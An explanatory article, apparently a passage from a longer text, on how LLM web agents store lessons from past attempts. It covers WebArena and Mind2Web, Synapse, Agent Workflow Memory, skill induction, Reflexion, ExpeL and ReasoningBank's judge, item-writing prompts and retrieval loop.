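# How web agents learn from past attempts: distilling trajectories into reusable reasoning items

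## What is a web agent, and how can it learn without retraining?

A web agent is a program that operates websites on a person's behalf. The person types a request in ordinary language, such as "When was the last time I bought shampoo", and the program opens pages, follows links and fills in forms until it has an answer or has finished the job. A large language model, called the agent's backbone model, makes the decisions. It takes in text and generates a continuation. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that its makers adjust during training and then leave alone.

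Web agents often fail, and they tend to fail in the same way when they try a task again. One remedy is to retrain the model on its own attempts, which takes money, hardware and access to the weights. A cheaper remedy is to keep the model as it is and change its input. After each task, the agent writes a few short lessons to a text file, and before the next task it looks up those that seem relevant. Several studies have since re-tested the version of this idea in *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

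### One task, step by step

A browser holds a web page as a tree of elements, including headings, links, buttons, text boxes, and many containers that only affect layout. Pages from the real sites recorded in *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) had 1,135 elements on average. Agents usually read a shorter text version called the accessibility tree, which browsers build for screen readers and similar aids. It keeps the elements that matter for the page's content and gives each one's role (such as link), text, and properties such as whether it can take keyboard focus.

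*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) puts a number in front of every page element so that the model can refer to it. Its instructions to the agent include an example of a first step, in which the user wants restaurants near a place called ABC and the browser shows a map site. Element 164 in the page's outline is a search box. The model first writes a thought, noting that the page has a search box and that the site understands searches of the form "restaurants near". It then writes the action `type [164] [restaurants near ABC] [1]`, where the final 1 means "press Enter". The program around the model carries out the action in a browser, waits for the next page, and gives the model an outline of it.

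The same instructions include an example of how a task ends. The user wants the price of an HP fax machine, and the outline has a link with the product's name, the text "$279.49" and an "Add to Cart" button. The model reasons that the answer is already on the page and issues `stop [$279.49]`, which ends the attempt.

Each round of observing, reasoning and acting is a step, and the full record of an attempt is a trajectory. Besides typing and stopping, an agent can only click, hover, scroll, press keys, switch tabs, go back or open a URL.

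An agent keeps some notes while it works. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) prints a prompt from BrowserGym, a widely used framework for running web agents. The prompt contains the task, the outline of the current page, and a list of earlier steps with their actions and any notes the model chose to write. On a task about reviews of an Xbox controller charger, the model noted that the product should be under "Video Games". The prompt omits the outlines of earlier pages because they would take up too much room.

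Researchers measure that room in tokens, the word fragments a model splits text into. The number of tokens determines what a model call costs, and a model can read only so many at once. Ouyang and colleagues' agent used about 50,800 tokens per task without memory of past tasks. A lesson of a few sentences is small next to that, but it adds to the cost of every step because it is part of the instructions, which the model rereads each time.

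Every attempt also has a step limit. Zhou and colleagues set it at 30 steps, as did Ouyang and colleagues, while Miyai and colleagues allowed 50 for their more tedious tasks. Without a limit, some attempts would never end. In 2023, one GPT-4 agent kept typing "DMV area" into a search box that already contained those words until it reached the limit.

### Why the next task starts from nothing

When the attempt ends, the program discards the prompt, including its notes, and the model's weights remain unchanged. The next task begins with the same model and a fresh prompt. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* that without some mechanism to record and reuse experience, "every episode leaves the agent unchanged". The same is true of language models outside the browser. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), an earlier method for giving a model a persistent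 text memory, starts from the observation that models ordinarily handle each query separately and keep no insight from previous ones.

Zhou and colleagues asked a GPT-4 agent for the best-selling product of 2022 in an online store's admin panel. The agent answered from the panel's homepage, which lists best sellers only from recent purchases. The right figure was in a report that the user has to generate. If the agent were next asked for the best seller of 2021, nothing from the first attempt would steer it to the report.

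Zhou and colleagues also wrote many of their tasks as variations on a template, which let them check how consistently an agent performs on similar tasks. GPT-4 solved every variation for only four of 61 templates. Some of that inconsistency comes from differences in difficulty rather than forgetting (copying one project on a code-hosting site is much easier than copying all of Facebook's projects). Still, the researchers saw an opportunity for agents to reuse strategies that had worked before.

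An experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that a few sentences in a prompt can change what a fixed model does, for better or worse. Their instructions included a sentence telling the agent to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible. With that sentence, GPT-4 completed 11.70% of all tasks and wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible ones. Without it, GPT-4 completed 14.41%. Removing the sentence raised success on feasible tasks from 8.63% to 13.02%, but lowered it on impossible tasks from 77.78% to 44.44%. The net gain was only about 22 tasks, but it came from removing one sentence of advice that sounded sensible.

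People already do this by hand. Miyai and colleagues gave their agents a page of tips for each site, with the same content as the tips OpenAI wrote for its own web agent. One tip is that a "subreddit" in the task means a "forum" on the forum site, and another is that there is no point trying to export files in the admin panel. Memory methods aim to have the agent write similar text itself, based on its own attempts.

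### Learning over a stream of tasks

Researchers call this test-time learning, in which the agent improves while in use, over a sequence of tasks q₁, q₂, …, qₙ, with its weights fixed. The agent must finish each task before it sees the next, and it cannot return to earlier ones.

Write A for the set of allowed actions, o₁…oₜ for the pages the agent has observed so far in the current task, and a₁…aₜ₋₁ for the actions it has taken. An agent without memory is then a rule π, a policy, that picks the next action from these and the request:

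aₜ = π(qᵢ, o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁ ; A)

The agent with memory has one more term, the text memory M as it stood after the previous task:

aₜ = π(qᵢ, o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁ ; Mᵢ₋₁, A)

After the task, a separate procedure C reads the trajectory τᵢ and updates the memory:

Mᵢ = C(Mᵢ₋₁, qᵢ, τᵢ)

M₀ is empty, so the first task runs without any help. The rule π is always the same backbone model, and only M changes from one task to the next. In Ouyang and colleagues' implementation, a selection from M is added as text to the model's instructions. The model also uses its own earlier reasoning in place of old pages, though the formula might suggest that it rereads every one.

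The setting is hard mainly because the agent isn't told whether it was right. In *StreamBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark for improvement over a stream, the agent gets a signal after each answer, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. In Ouyang and colleagues' setting, only the researchers see the scores from the benchmark's checker. The agent has to judge its own attempts, and a wrong judgment can put a wrong lesson into M. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) also found, in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, that shuffling the tasks can turn a gain from memory into a loss.

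As M grows, the agent needs a way to find the relevant part. It usually does this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a specialised model computes from a piece of text, and these numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with very many dimensions. The model is trained to place texts with similar meanings near each other, even when they share few words. For example, "When was the last time I bought shampoo" should be close to "What is the date when I made my first purchase on this site?", because both concern a customer's order history, and far from a request to copy a software project.

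Cosine similarity is a common measure of closeness. For two lists u and v it is u·v / (|u||v|), the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. Ouyang and colleagues embed each request and use cosine similarity to compare it with the requests of earlier tasks. Similar requests may need different advice, and Huang and colleagues warn that irrelevant results add noise that can make an agent less useful.

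### WebArena: live copies of real sites

Most tests of these methods use the environment that Zhou and colleagues built. Live websites change from week to week and block automated visitors, so the team made working copies that researchers can run on their own machines and reset. The environment includes a shop with about 90,000 products, the admin panel of an online store, a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, a forum that imitates Reddit, and a map of the northeastern United States. The agent starts out logged in, either as a customer with a purchase history or as a shop owner with full rights.

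WebArena has 812 tasks generated from 241 templates. The templates matter for memory research because a stream of these tasks contains many near-repeats, so a lesson from one variation can help with others. In some tasks the agent must find information, while in others it must reach a particular page or make a change, such as deleting a scammer's reviews. A few tasks are deliberately impossible. For instance, the shop lists no contact number, so the right response to a request for it is "N/A".

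A program decides whether the agent succeeded by looking at the outcome, so any route to the goal counts. If the task is to answer a question, the program compares the answer with a reference by exact match, by looking for required phrases, or, where wording can vary, by asking a language model whether the two mean the same thing. If the task is to change something on the site, the program inspects the site. For example, if the task was to ask on the forum "whether I need a car in NYC", the program finds the newest post, confirms from its address that it went to the NYC forum, and looks for "a car in NYC" in the body.

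Computer science graduate students completed 78% of a sample of these tasks. The best agent of 2023 completed 14%, and Ye and colleagues' 2026 agent completes more than half without memory.

Many studies leave out the map tasks. Miyai and colleagues report that the map's location search stopped returning results in April 2025. They also report that the search accepts only rigid phrasings and that agents answered some map questions from general knowledge without really browsing. Ouyang and colleagues followed them in dropping the map tasks, which leaves 684 tasks.

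| Site | Full benchmark | Without the map |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 187 | 187 |
| Shop admin panel | 182 | 182 |
| GitLab | 180 | 180 |
| Forum | 106 | 106 |
| Map | 109 | none |
| Several sites at once | 48 | 29 |
| Total | 812 | 684 |

The 19 multi-site tasks removed along with the map presumably needed it. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Both versions also contain flawed tasks, and Miyai and colleagues found flaws in roughly a fifth of the 684.

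### Mind2Web: recorded pages

To get breadth, Deng and colleagues paid crowd workers to propose tasks on 137 popular websites and then demonstrate them. They saved a snapshot of every page along the way and collected 2,350 tasks, which average 7.3 actions each. At each step, the model receives the saved page instead of a live one, along with the correct earlier actions, and has to identify the right element and the operation to perform on it.

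This makes Mind2Web a test of single decisions. The agent never has to recover from a wrong click, because each step starts from the correct history. But the scoring can penalise a sensible route that the worker didn't take. A task counts as a success only if every step is right. On familiar sites, Deng and colleagues' best model got 52.0% of steps right but only 5.2% of tasks.

The benchmark has three test sets that differ increasingly from its 1,009 training tasks. The cross-task set has 252 new tasks on websites that also occur in training. The cross-website set has 177 tasks on new websites of a kind seen in training, and the cross-domain set has 912 tasks from two areas absent from training, information and services. Studies of memory do no training, but they use the three sets to measure how far lessons transfer.

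Deng and colleagues' trained models scored more than ten percentage points lower in step accuracy on unfamiliar sites than on familiar ones, and hardly any lower still when the whole subject area was new. This suggests that the layout and quirks of individual websites were the main obstacle, at least for models of that period.

### Success rate and average steps

Two numbers recur in this research. The success rate is the share of tasks that the benchmark's checker marks as complete:

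SR = (1/n) × Σ successᵢ, where successᵢ is 1 or 0

On 684 tasks, one percentage point is about seven tasks. On the 29 multi-site tasks, one task is 3.4 points, so large swings there mean little. The success rate also averages over the whole stream, including the early tasks, when the memory was nearly empty.

Average steps is the mean length of an attempt:

AS = (1/n) × Σ stepsᵢ

The average number of steps is used only for WebArena, since every Mind2Web task has a fixed number of steps. Taking fewer steps saves time and usually costs less. But the average includes failed attempts, so an agent that gives up early will look efficient, as GPT-4 would have when it declared half of the feasible tasks impossible. A fall in average steps is an improvement only if the success rate doesn't also fall, and it is more convincing when researchers report successful and failed attempts separately, as Ouyang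 and colleagues do for four of the WebArena sites.

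## What can an agent keep from a past attempt?

The procedure C updates an agent's memory using the whole trajectory of a past attempt. Some versions save the attempt almost as it happened, while others save a general routine, a function that the agent can run, or a sentence of advice.

A task from WebArena's shop, "What is the date when I made my first purchase on this site?", shows how much these records differ. Suppose an agent tries it twice. On the first try, it opens the customer's account page, finds a table headed "Recent Orders" and reports the oldest date in it. This answer is wrong because the table holds only the last few orders. On the second try, it opens the full order list, which has four pages and starts with the newest order. It goes to page 4 and reports the date in the bottom row, 3/2/22.

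### Whole attempts as examples

A language model often handles an unfamiliar task better if its prompt includes a few solved examples. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Synapse*, used complete successful trajectories as those examples. From the second attempt at the first-purchase task, a memory of this kind would store something like this:

```
Task: What is the date when I made my first purchase on this site?
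Page: shop home page, [227] link "My Account"
Action: click [227]
Page: account page, table "Recent Orders", [1742] link "My Orders"
Action: click [1742]
Page: orders 1-10 of 37, [1788] link "Page 4"
Action: click [1788]
Page: orders 31-37 of 37, bottom row dated 3/2/22
Action: stop [3/2/22]
```

The page descriptions here are much shorter than real pages. In 2023 a single real page could fill a model's context window, so Synapse trims pages before storing or showing them. For Mind2Web, Zheng and colleagues ranked each page's elements by relevance with a small model trained by Deng and colleagues, then kept only the top five elements of the current page and the top three of each earlier page. MindAct, the agent that Deng and colleagues published with Mind2Web, kept 50. Trimming to fewer elements often removed the one the agent needed (only 53% of the trimmed pages still contained it, compared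 with 86% when 50 were kept), but the agent got more steps right.

Synapse stores each trajectory under an embedding of the website's name, its subject area and the task description. For a new task, Synapse retrieves the trajectories with the nearest embeddings and puts them in the prompt. In the original tests, the stored trajectories were demonstrations, so none of them recorded a failure.

Synapse's results are now dated. It completed 99.2% of attempts on MiniWoB++, a set of small artificial web pages, with demonstrations for 48 of the 64 tasks. On Mind2Web with GPT-3.5, it got 56% more steps right than MindAct. Most of this relative gain came from trimming the pages shown to the model, which gave a 32% gain by itself. Adding whole trajectories as examples raised the gain to 50%, and choosing them by similarity raised it to 56%.

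A stored trajectory keeps everything about the attempt, including details that mislead. In the record above, the link numbers are valid only on those pages, and 3/2/22 is the wrong answer for any other customer.

### Workflows

A more abstract approach keeps the order of actions and removes the details. *Agent Workflow Memory* (AWM; Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a workflow, which consists of a short description of a goal and a series of steps. Each step gives the state of the page in words, the reasoning behind the next action, and the action itself.

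A language model writes the workflows. It follows instructions to find sets of actions that recur across tasks and to write each one up as a routine of at least two steps, without overlaps, using descriptive variable names for anything that changes from task to task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request to buy dry cat food on Amazon and have it delivered. The whole request is unlikely to come up again, but many requests include searching for a product, so the model should write a workflow for the search alone, with `{product-name}` in place of "dry cat food".

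For the first-purchase task, the workflow would look roughly like this:

```
Workflow: find the date of the earliest order
The account page is open. To see every order, I need the full order list.
click('{my-orders-link}')
The list starts with the newest order, so the earliest is on the last page.
click('{last-page-link}')
The last page of orders is open. I will report the date in the bottom row.
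send_msg_to_user('{order-date}')
```

The model sometimes leaves details in. One published workflow, for opening a forum on WebArena's Reddit copy, starts with `click('42')`, which works only while the "Forums" link keeps that number.

AWM keeps a separate memory for each website and puts all of that site's workflows in the agent's prompt, so it doesn't need to search for relevant ones. In the original tests, each memory held only about seven workflows, and the agent used at least one workflow in 94% of WebArena tasks.

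Small workflows can become parts of larger ones. On WebArena's map site, the agent first learned a workflow for finding a place by its name. When a later task required a place's zip code, the agent followed that workflow and then worked out the remaining steps itself. After it succeeded, the model wrote a new workflow for getting a zip code, which included the search. In the shop, a workflow for opening the order list, learned from a question about shampoo, could become part of the workflow above in the same way.

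AWM has two modes. In the offline mode, someone supplies solved examples in advance. The model reads all the examples for one website in a single prompt and writes a set of workflows, which stays fixed during testing. The online mode needs no examples and suits the stream of tasks q₁, q₂, …, qₙ. After each task, AWM calls a language model a second time to judge whether the attempt succeeded. If so, the model turns the attempt into workflows and adds them to the memory before the next task. Otherwise, AWM keeps nothing from the attempt.

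Offline workflows come from correct demonstrations, but these may not match the tasks the agent faces. For example, Mind2Web's training tasks for Amazon are about buying items, while some of its test tasks are about applying for jobs there. Online workflows come from the agent's actual tasks, but a failed attempt can become a workflow if it is wrongly judged successful. On Mind2Web's cross-task set, the agent got 45.1% of steps right with offline workflows and 43.6% with online ones. On the cross-domain set, where the training examples are least relevant, it got 32.6% right with offline workflows and 35.5% with online ones. Using both sets of workflows together never beat the better of the two.

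### What AWM's two headline gains compare

Wang and colleagues reported relative gains of 24.6% on Mind2Web and 51.1% on WebArena. A relative gain is the increase divided by the baseline's score, so the same increase gives a larger relative gain when the baseline is weaker. Both results used GPT-4, and the WebArena result used the June 2023 version.

| Test | Measure | Baseline | Baseline score | AWM | Relative gain |
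|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web cross-task, offline | steps right | MindAct | 36.2% | 45.1% | 24.6% |
| WebArena, online | tasks completed | BrowserGym, published score | 23.5% | 35.5% | 51.1% |
| WebArena, online | tasks completed | BrowserGym, same page input as AWM | 15.0% | 35.5% | 137% |

The Mind2Web figure counts single steps. The share of whole tasks with every step right rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, or from about five to twelve of the 252 tasks. AWM's agent also used a different prompt format from MindAct's, closer to Synapse's, so workflows may not explain the whole difference. With workflows, the agent chose the right element more often, but its score for performing the right operation on it fell from 60.6 to 57.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that it sometimes followed a workflow when the page required a different action.

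The 51.1% gain on WebArena is relative to the best published score for BrowserGym, the framework that also ran AWM's agent. That BrowserGym agent read both the page's HTML and its accessibility tree, while AWM's agent read only the tree. BrowserGym scored 15.0% with the tree alone, and by this closer comparison the workflows more than doubled the success rate. (The 15.0% may be slightly too low, since the separate scores for the five sites work out to at least 17% overall.) The agent with workflows also took fewer steps per task, averaging 5.9 against 7.9.

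Some of this gain could come from near-repeats among WebArena's tasks, so Wang and colleagues also ran AWM on a subset with only one task per template. AWM completed 33.2% of these tasks, compared with 20.5% for BrowserGym with the same page input. So the workflows helped with new kinds of task, at least on sites the agent had already visited.

Agents have improved a great deal since then, and later studies have re-tested AWM with stronger models.

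### Routines as code

When a workflow is in the prompt, the agent still has to produce every click itself. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of AWM in which the agent could call each workflow as a single action. For example, `login(username, password)` would fill in both boxes and press the button. The agent used these actions in only 18.5% of tasks, and some of them failed because a fixed sequence can't adapt when the page changes partway through. When a user types "New York" into a flight search, the site may offer a list of nearby airports, and the function can't choose one because it runs without checking the page between steps.

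Programs have a compensating advantage, which is that one can run them to see whether they work. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, built a method around this, called Agent Skill Induction. As in online AWM, a language model first judges the attempt, and the method uses only attempts judged successful. It then cleans up the record by deleting steps that caused errors and cutting the agent's reasoning to one short sentence per step. From what remains, the model writes one or more Python functions, which the researchers call skills. For the first-purchase task, the result might be:

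```python
def open_order_history():
    """Open the full list of the customer's past orders."""
    click('My Account')
    click('My Orders')
```

The function stops there because the link to the last page appears only after the order list has loaded. The agent would have to look at the list and choose that link itself.

Before storing the function, the method tests it on the task it came from. The model rewrites the old attempt to use the new function. In this example, the rewritten attempt is a call to `open_order_history()`, a click on page 4 and the answer 3/2/22. It then deletes every ordinary action after the last function call, because otherwise the replay would end with the correct date even if the function had done nothing. The agent runs the shortened sequence in the browser and finishes the task from there. The function enters the library only if the judge accepts the new attempt,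 the attempt called a new function, and every such call changed the page. On WebArena's shop, new functions passed only 15.6% of the time.

In the policy π, a workflow adds to the memory M, while a skill adds to the set of allowed actions A. An agent with skills can open the order list in one step instead of two. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the backbone model, the agent completed 40.4% of WebArena tasks with skills, compared with 32.7% without them.

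The test requires revisiting the site for a task that is already finished, which isn't always possible when tasks arrive in a stream. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) omitted the test when adapting the method to a setting without replays.

In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), the agent learns from practice attempts. It visits a new site before it has any work to do there and proposes short tasks for itself, some of which involve extracting data from pages. When a language model judges that an attempt succeeded, the agent turns it into a Python function that controls the browser directly. It then tests the function, using arguments the model generates if necessary, and revises it if it fails. Each function has a log of its use. The log for a function that identifies pills on Drugs.com records an error caused by the page having several "Search" buttons, and a later version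 that selects the right one.

For the shop, a practice task could be to collect the customer's past orders. The stored function would open the order list, follow the "Next" link to the last page, and return every order with its date. The agent could then answer the first-purchase question with one call, even though nobody had asked that question before.

SkillWeaver used GPT-4o for 160 rounds of practice and testing on each site. The resulting functions raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena by 31.8% in relative terms. They also helped the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which had not practised, by up to 54.3%.

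### Advice in words

All of these records come from successful attempts and preserve a sequence of actions. The first attempt at the first-purchase task stopped at the "Recent Orders" table, so it has no sequence worth repeating, but a sentence about what went wrong could still be useful.

The best-known early method of writing such sentences is Reflexion, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023). When an attempt fails, a language model reads the trajectory and writes a paragraph on the mistake, and the agent tries the same task again with that paragraph in its prompt. The method usually keeps only the last one to three of these reflections. After the failed first-purchase attempt, the reflection might read:

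> I reported the oldest date in the "Recent Orders" table, but that table does not list every order. In the next trial, I will open "My Orders", go to the last page and read the bottom row.

A reflection is advice about one task in one place. In a published example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp but fails because it looks for the lamp on the wrong desk. The reflection includes the lamp's location, desk 1, and the agent goes straight there on the second trial. The location helps only because the room is the same on every trial.

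With this method, a GPT-3 agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of trials. The method worked less well on WebShop, a simulated online store, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't helpful. They thought product search required more varied exploration than the method encouraged.

*JEF-Hinter* (Nekoei, Jaiswal et al., 2025) turns past attempts into hints, each of which gives advice for a kind of task. A language model writes the hints offline from a collection of old attempts, successful or not. Long attempts are a problem here too, since the text of one page can exceed 10,000 tokens, so a model first picks out the one or two steps that mattered most, such as a mistake or the moment that decided the outcome. The model that writes the hint then receives the agent's reasoning and actions from the whole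 attempt, but only the pages around those steps. This cuts the text by 80% to 95%.

The instructions limit a hint to a single line of fewer than 256 tokens, and forbid user names, element numbers and text copied from the task. A separate line gives its topic. From the first-purchase attempts, the method might store:

> **Topic:** finding the earliest or latest entry in an order list
>
> **Hint:** Open the full order list instead of the 'Recent Orders' table, check how it is sorted, and go to the last page if the newest orders come first.

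Nekoei and colleagues describe a very similar case from the store's admin panel. The agent was asked who had the most cancelled orders, and it undercounted because it read only the first page and left old filters on. With a hint to clear the filters and go through every page, it answered correctly.

They also tested whether selecting decisive steps improves the hints. On WorkArena-L1, a set of office tasks in the business software ServiceNow, a GPT-5 agent scored 0.661 without hints, 0.715 with hints written from one complete attempt, and 0.770 with hints written from the decisive steps of two attempts. The last kind also drew on a comparison between attempts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of selecting steps. GPT-5-mini's score on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, rose only from 0.32 to 0.34, with a standard error of 0.03.

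*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the most general records. Its agent first works through a set of training tasks and retries each failed one with the help of reflections. A language model then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, and looks for common patterns in groups of successes at different tasks. It uses what it finds to maintain a single numbered list of rules, which the researchers call insights.

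The model can add a rule, edit one, vote one up or vote one down. A new rule starts with a score of two. An edit or an upvote adds one point, a downvote takes one away, and a rule that reaches zero leaves the list. This gives the method a way to drop bad lessons, which matters because even successful attempts can contain poor choices. For the first-purchase task, comparing the two attempts might produce:

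> When a question asks for the first or last item, make sure that the list is complete before answering.

This insight no longer mentions orders, so it would apply equally to the oldest post on a forum. At test time, the agent sees all the insights and the most similar successful trajectories from training, so ExpeL combines the most abstract kind of record with the most literal. In 2023, with GPT-4 writing the insights and GPT-3.5 acting on them, ExpeL raised the success rate from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA, a set of questions to answer from Wikipedia, and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld.

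Zhao and colleagues also tried giving the reflections to the model that wrote the insights. On HotpotQA this lowered the success rate to 29%, barely above that of the agent without memory. They suspect that some reflections contained invented explanations that ended up in the insights.

### What the earlier web memories left out

Ouyang and colleagues had two criticisms of the memory methods that preceded ReasoningBank. One was that these methods learned mostly from successes. Synapse and AWM, the two they used for comparison, both discard the attempt that stopped at the "Recent Orders" table, even though it reveals a mistake to avoid. An agent could repeat that mistake on every question about old orders without ever recording it.

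The other complaint was that these memories recorded particular actions but not the reasoning behind them. The workflow for finding the earliest order is of little use when a user asks for the first change to a GitLab project, because the links are different and the workflow doesn't include the general point that a short list on a summary page may be incomplete.

Reflexion and ExpeL learned from failures before ReasoningBank did. But Reflexion uses its lessons to retry the same task, and ExpeL needs a separate training phase in which the agent can repeat tasks and the environment signals success. An agent handling a stream of users' requests can't repeat tasks and gets no success signal. JEF-Hinter, which appeared at about the same time as ReasoningBank, also learns from failures, but it works offline from attempts that already have scores.

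ReasoningBank's reasoning items are short pieces of strategic advice. The agent writes them as it works through a stream of tasks, after both successes and failures, and relies only on its own judgment to decide which attempts succeeded.

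## How does an attempt become a reasoning item?

After the agent finishes a task, ReasoningBank calls the backbone model twice more, once to judge whether the attempt succeeded and once to write the lessons. This is the same model that runs the agent, with different instructions for each job. The two calls use about 3,700 tokens per task, compared with about 49,000 for browsing. The rest of the method is ordinary code that compares embeddings and adds entries to a file.

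Each reasoning item has three fields. The title names a strategy in a few words, the description sums it up in one sentence, and the content gives the advice. For the mistake in the shop's first-purchase task, the model might write the item below. The wording is illustrative, but Ouyang and colleagues require this layout.

```
# Memory Item 1
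## Title: Use the complete history
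## Description: Summary tables can leave out older records.
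## Content: When a question concerns the first, last or total of
past records, open the complete list instead of a summary. Check how
the list is sorted, and go to its last page if the newest records
come first.
```

The pseudocode for the whole loop is a few lines long. Four of those lines set a temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each word is. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely word.

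```
bank = []
for q in task_stream:
    e = embed(q)
    nearest = entry in bank whose request is most similar to q, by e

    prompt = agent_instructions
    if nearest exists:
        prompt += title and content of each item in nearest
        prompt += "at each step, say whether you will use each item"

    trajectory = run_agent(q, prompt, temperature=0.7, max_steps=30)
    verdict = judge(q, trajectory, temperature=0.0)

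    if verdict == "success":
        items = write_items("why did this work?",
                            q, trajectory, temperature=1.0)
    else:
        items = write_items("why did this fail, and how to prevent it?",
                            q, trajectory, temperature=1.0)

    bank.append(q, e, trajectory, items)      # at most 3 items
```

Judging, writing and appending make up the procedure C, which updates the memory after each task. C never changes an existing entry, so Mᵢ is Mᵢ₋₁ plus one new entry.

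### Before the first click

When a request arrives, the program embeds it with Google's gemini-embedding-001 model and compares it with every earlier request by cosine similarity. It then gives the agent all the items from the most similar past task, which is never more than three items. Ouyang and colleagues also tried using two, three and four past tasks, but one worked best.

This search uses only the wording of the requests, so an item's text doesn't affect whether the program finds it. The program then puts each item's title and content, but not its description, into the agent's prompt. In the default setup, the description therefore mainly helps people skim the bank.

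The program adds the items to the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads at every step. A short introduction tells the agent that the items come from past interaction and that it can use them when they seem relevant. Before acting at each step, the agent must "first explicitly discuss if you want to use each memory item or not".

That sentence matters because little else filters out bad matches. The code that Ouyang and colleagues released sets no minimum similarity, so the agent gets the nearest task's items even if that task has little in common with the new one. The agent then has to decide whether the items apply, using a prompt that leaves out the earlier request and the judge's verdict on that attempt.

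In one published case, an agent had to buy the best-rated and least expensive men's shoes with at least five reviews. Without memory, it took 29 steps, partly because it couldn't find where to filter for men's products. When it had memory, the agent cited a stored item in its reasoning, which was about navigating to the right category. It filtered the products first and finished in 10 steps.

An agent saying that it is using an item doesn't prove that the item changed its action, because the agent might have done the same thing without it. One way to check would be to alter or remove the item and see whether the agent behaves differently. The code from Ouyang and colleagues includes no such test.

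### The verdict

The judge reads the user's request, the trajectory, the final state of the web page and the agent's reply. It doesn't see the correct answer. Its instructions, which Ouyang and colleagues print in full, divide tasks into three types:

- **Finding information.** The reply must contain what the user wanted or state that it isn't available. The judge must also consider whether the agent did enough to support its answer. For example, an agent asked for a shop's top-searched items should have sorted them by number of searches.
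- **Reaching a page.** The judge looks at the actions and the final page, and ignores the reply.
- **Changing content.** The judge again relies on the actions and the final page.

The judge writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict of "success" or "failure". It runs at temperature 0 to make the verdict repeatable. It gives no partial credit, so an attempt that went wrong at the last step gets the same label as one that never found the right page. In a test on the shop tasks, the judge's verdict agreed with the benchmark's checker 72.7% of the time.

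The released code can also take the label from the benchmark's checker, but reproducing the paper's setting requires the judge.

### Two prompts for writing lessons

The verdict determines which of two prompts the model receives next. After a success, the model must first think about why the attempt worked and then summarise the insights. After a failure, it must first reflect on why the attempt failed and then write down lessons or strategies that would prevent the same failure. Because the analysis comes first, the model can draw on it when writing the items.

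In one failed shopping attempt, the agent typed an imprecise search query and got a long list of results, many of them irrelevant. Given the second prompt, the model identified the query as the main cause of the failure and wrote lessons about making searches more precise and using the site's filters.

In their later account of the method, Ouyang and colleagues compare what an agent might learn from success and from failure on pages that load results gradually. After a success, it might learn a routine of clicking the "Load More" button. After a failure, it might learn to check which page it is on before loading more, so that it doesn't get stuck scrolling forever. The second lesson includes a reason for the check, which may help the agent recognise other situations where it applies.

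Both prompts let the model write at most three items per attempt, and the items must not repeat or overlap with one another. Each item must have a title, a description and content. The code from Ouyang and colleagues shows that both prompts also include the line "do not mention specific websites, queries, or string contents". A string is a piece of literal text, such as a product name or a button label.

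This last rule pushes the model to write advice that applies to many attempts instead of a record of one. For instance, an item about a particular search phrase would rarely be useful again.

But the rule also excludes some facts that stay true. The most useful warning in the first-purchase task may be that the table headed "Recent Orders" is incomplete, and a model that follows the rule can't use that heading. It also couldn't write Miyai and colleagues' tip that a "subreddit" means a "forum". This exclusion looks more harmful in the released code, which keeps a separate bank for each WebArena site. An item learned in the shop is only available for other shop tasks, where the heading would still be correct.

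Several later studies adapted these prompts, some to produce more specific advice. In *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), a method for consolidating an agent's memory between tasks, the model must "prefer concrete, actionable procedures over abstract principles", but it still may not include product names, queries or literal text from the task. The prompt also changes the description, which must now state when the item applies or when it doesn't. The failure prompt in *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) contains both changes.

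Others still emphasized general advice but allowed only one item per attempt. *ExpHarness* (2026) does this in its version of the ReasoningBank prompt, and *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) does the same for coding agents, with a rule against mentioning specific files. Both limit the content field to one to three sentences. A later study that reports results for "ReasoningBank" may therefore have used somewhat different instructions from the original, which could partly explain a difference in results.

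### What the writer can see

In the WebArena code, the model that writes the reasoning items receives the agent's thoughts and actions from each step along with the request, but not the pages themselves.

The model can therefore learn about a page only from what the agent wrote about it. If the agent's thought was "I can see the orders, and the oldest is from this month", the trajectory contains no sign that the page also had a link to the full order list. The model might still guess from general knowledge about online shops that the list was incomplete.

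The judge is better placed because it sees the final page. Its reasoning could help the writer, and the released code can add that reasoning to the trajectory. *Routed Continual Learning* always includes it, ending the message to the model with the verdict and the judge's explanation. If the judge is wrong, though, the writer gets a wrong explanation as well as a wrong label.

Extraction runs at a temperature of 1.0, the highest of the three settings, so the same trajectory can produce different lessons on different runs. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the choice, but a higher temperature should make similar attempts less likely to all produce the same few sentences.

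ReasoningBank does not check whether an item is true or useful before adding it to the bank. Agent Skill Induction could test a new function by replaying a task. Written advice is harder to test this way because the agent might succeed without following it, and ReasoningBank also has no opportunity to repeat a task.

### An entry in the bank

Each entry in the bank holds the request, the full trajectory and the items, stored in a JSON file (a common text format for structured data). A second file holds the embeddings of the requests, so the program computes each one only once. The agent never reads the stored trajectories, but researchers can use them to trace a strange item back to the attempt behind it, or to write new items from the same attempts with a different prompt.

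Each run through the tasks starts with an empty bank. At three items per task, the 684 WebArena tasks can produce at most 2,052 items. The agent's prompt does not grow with the bank, because it includes only one past task's items.

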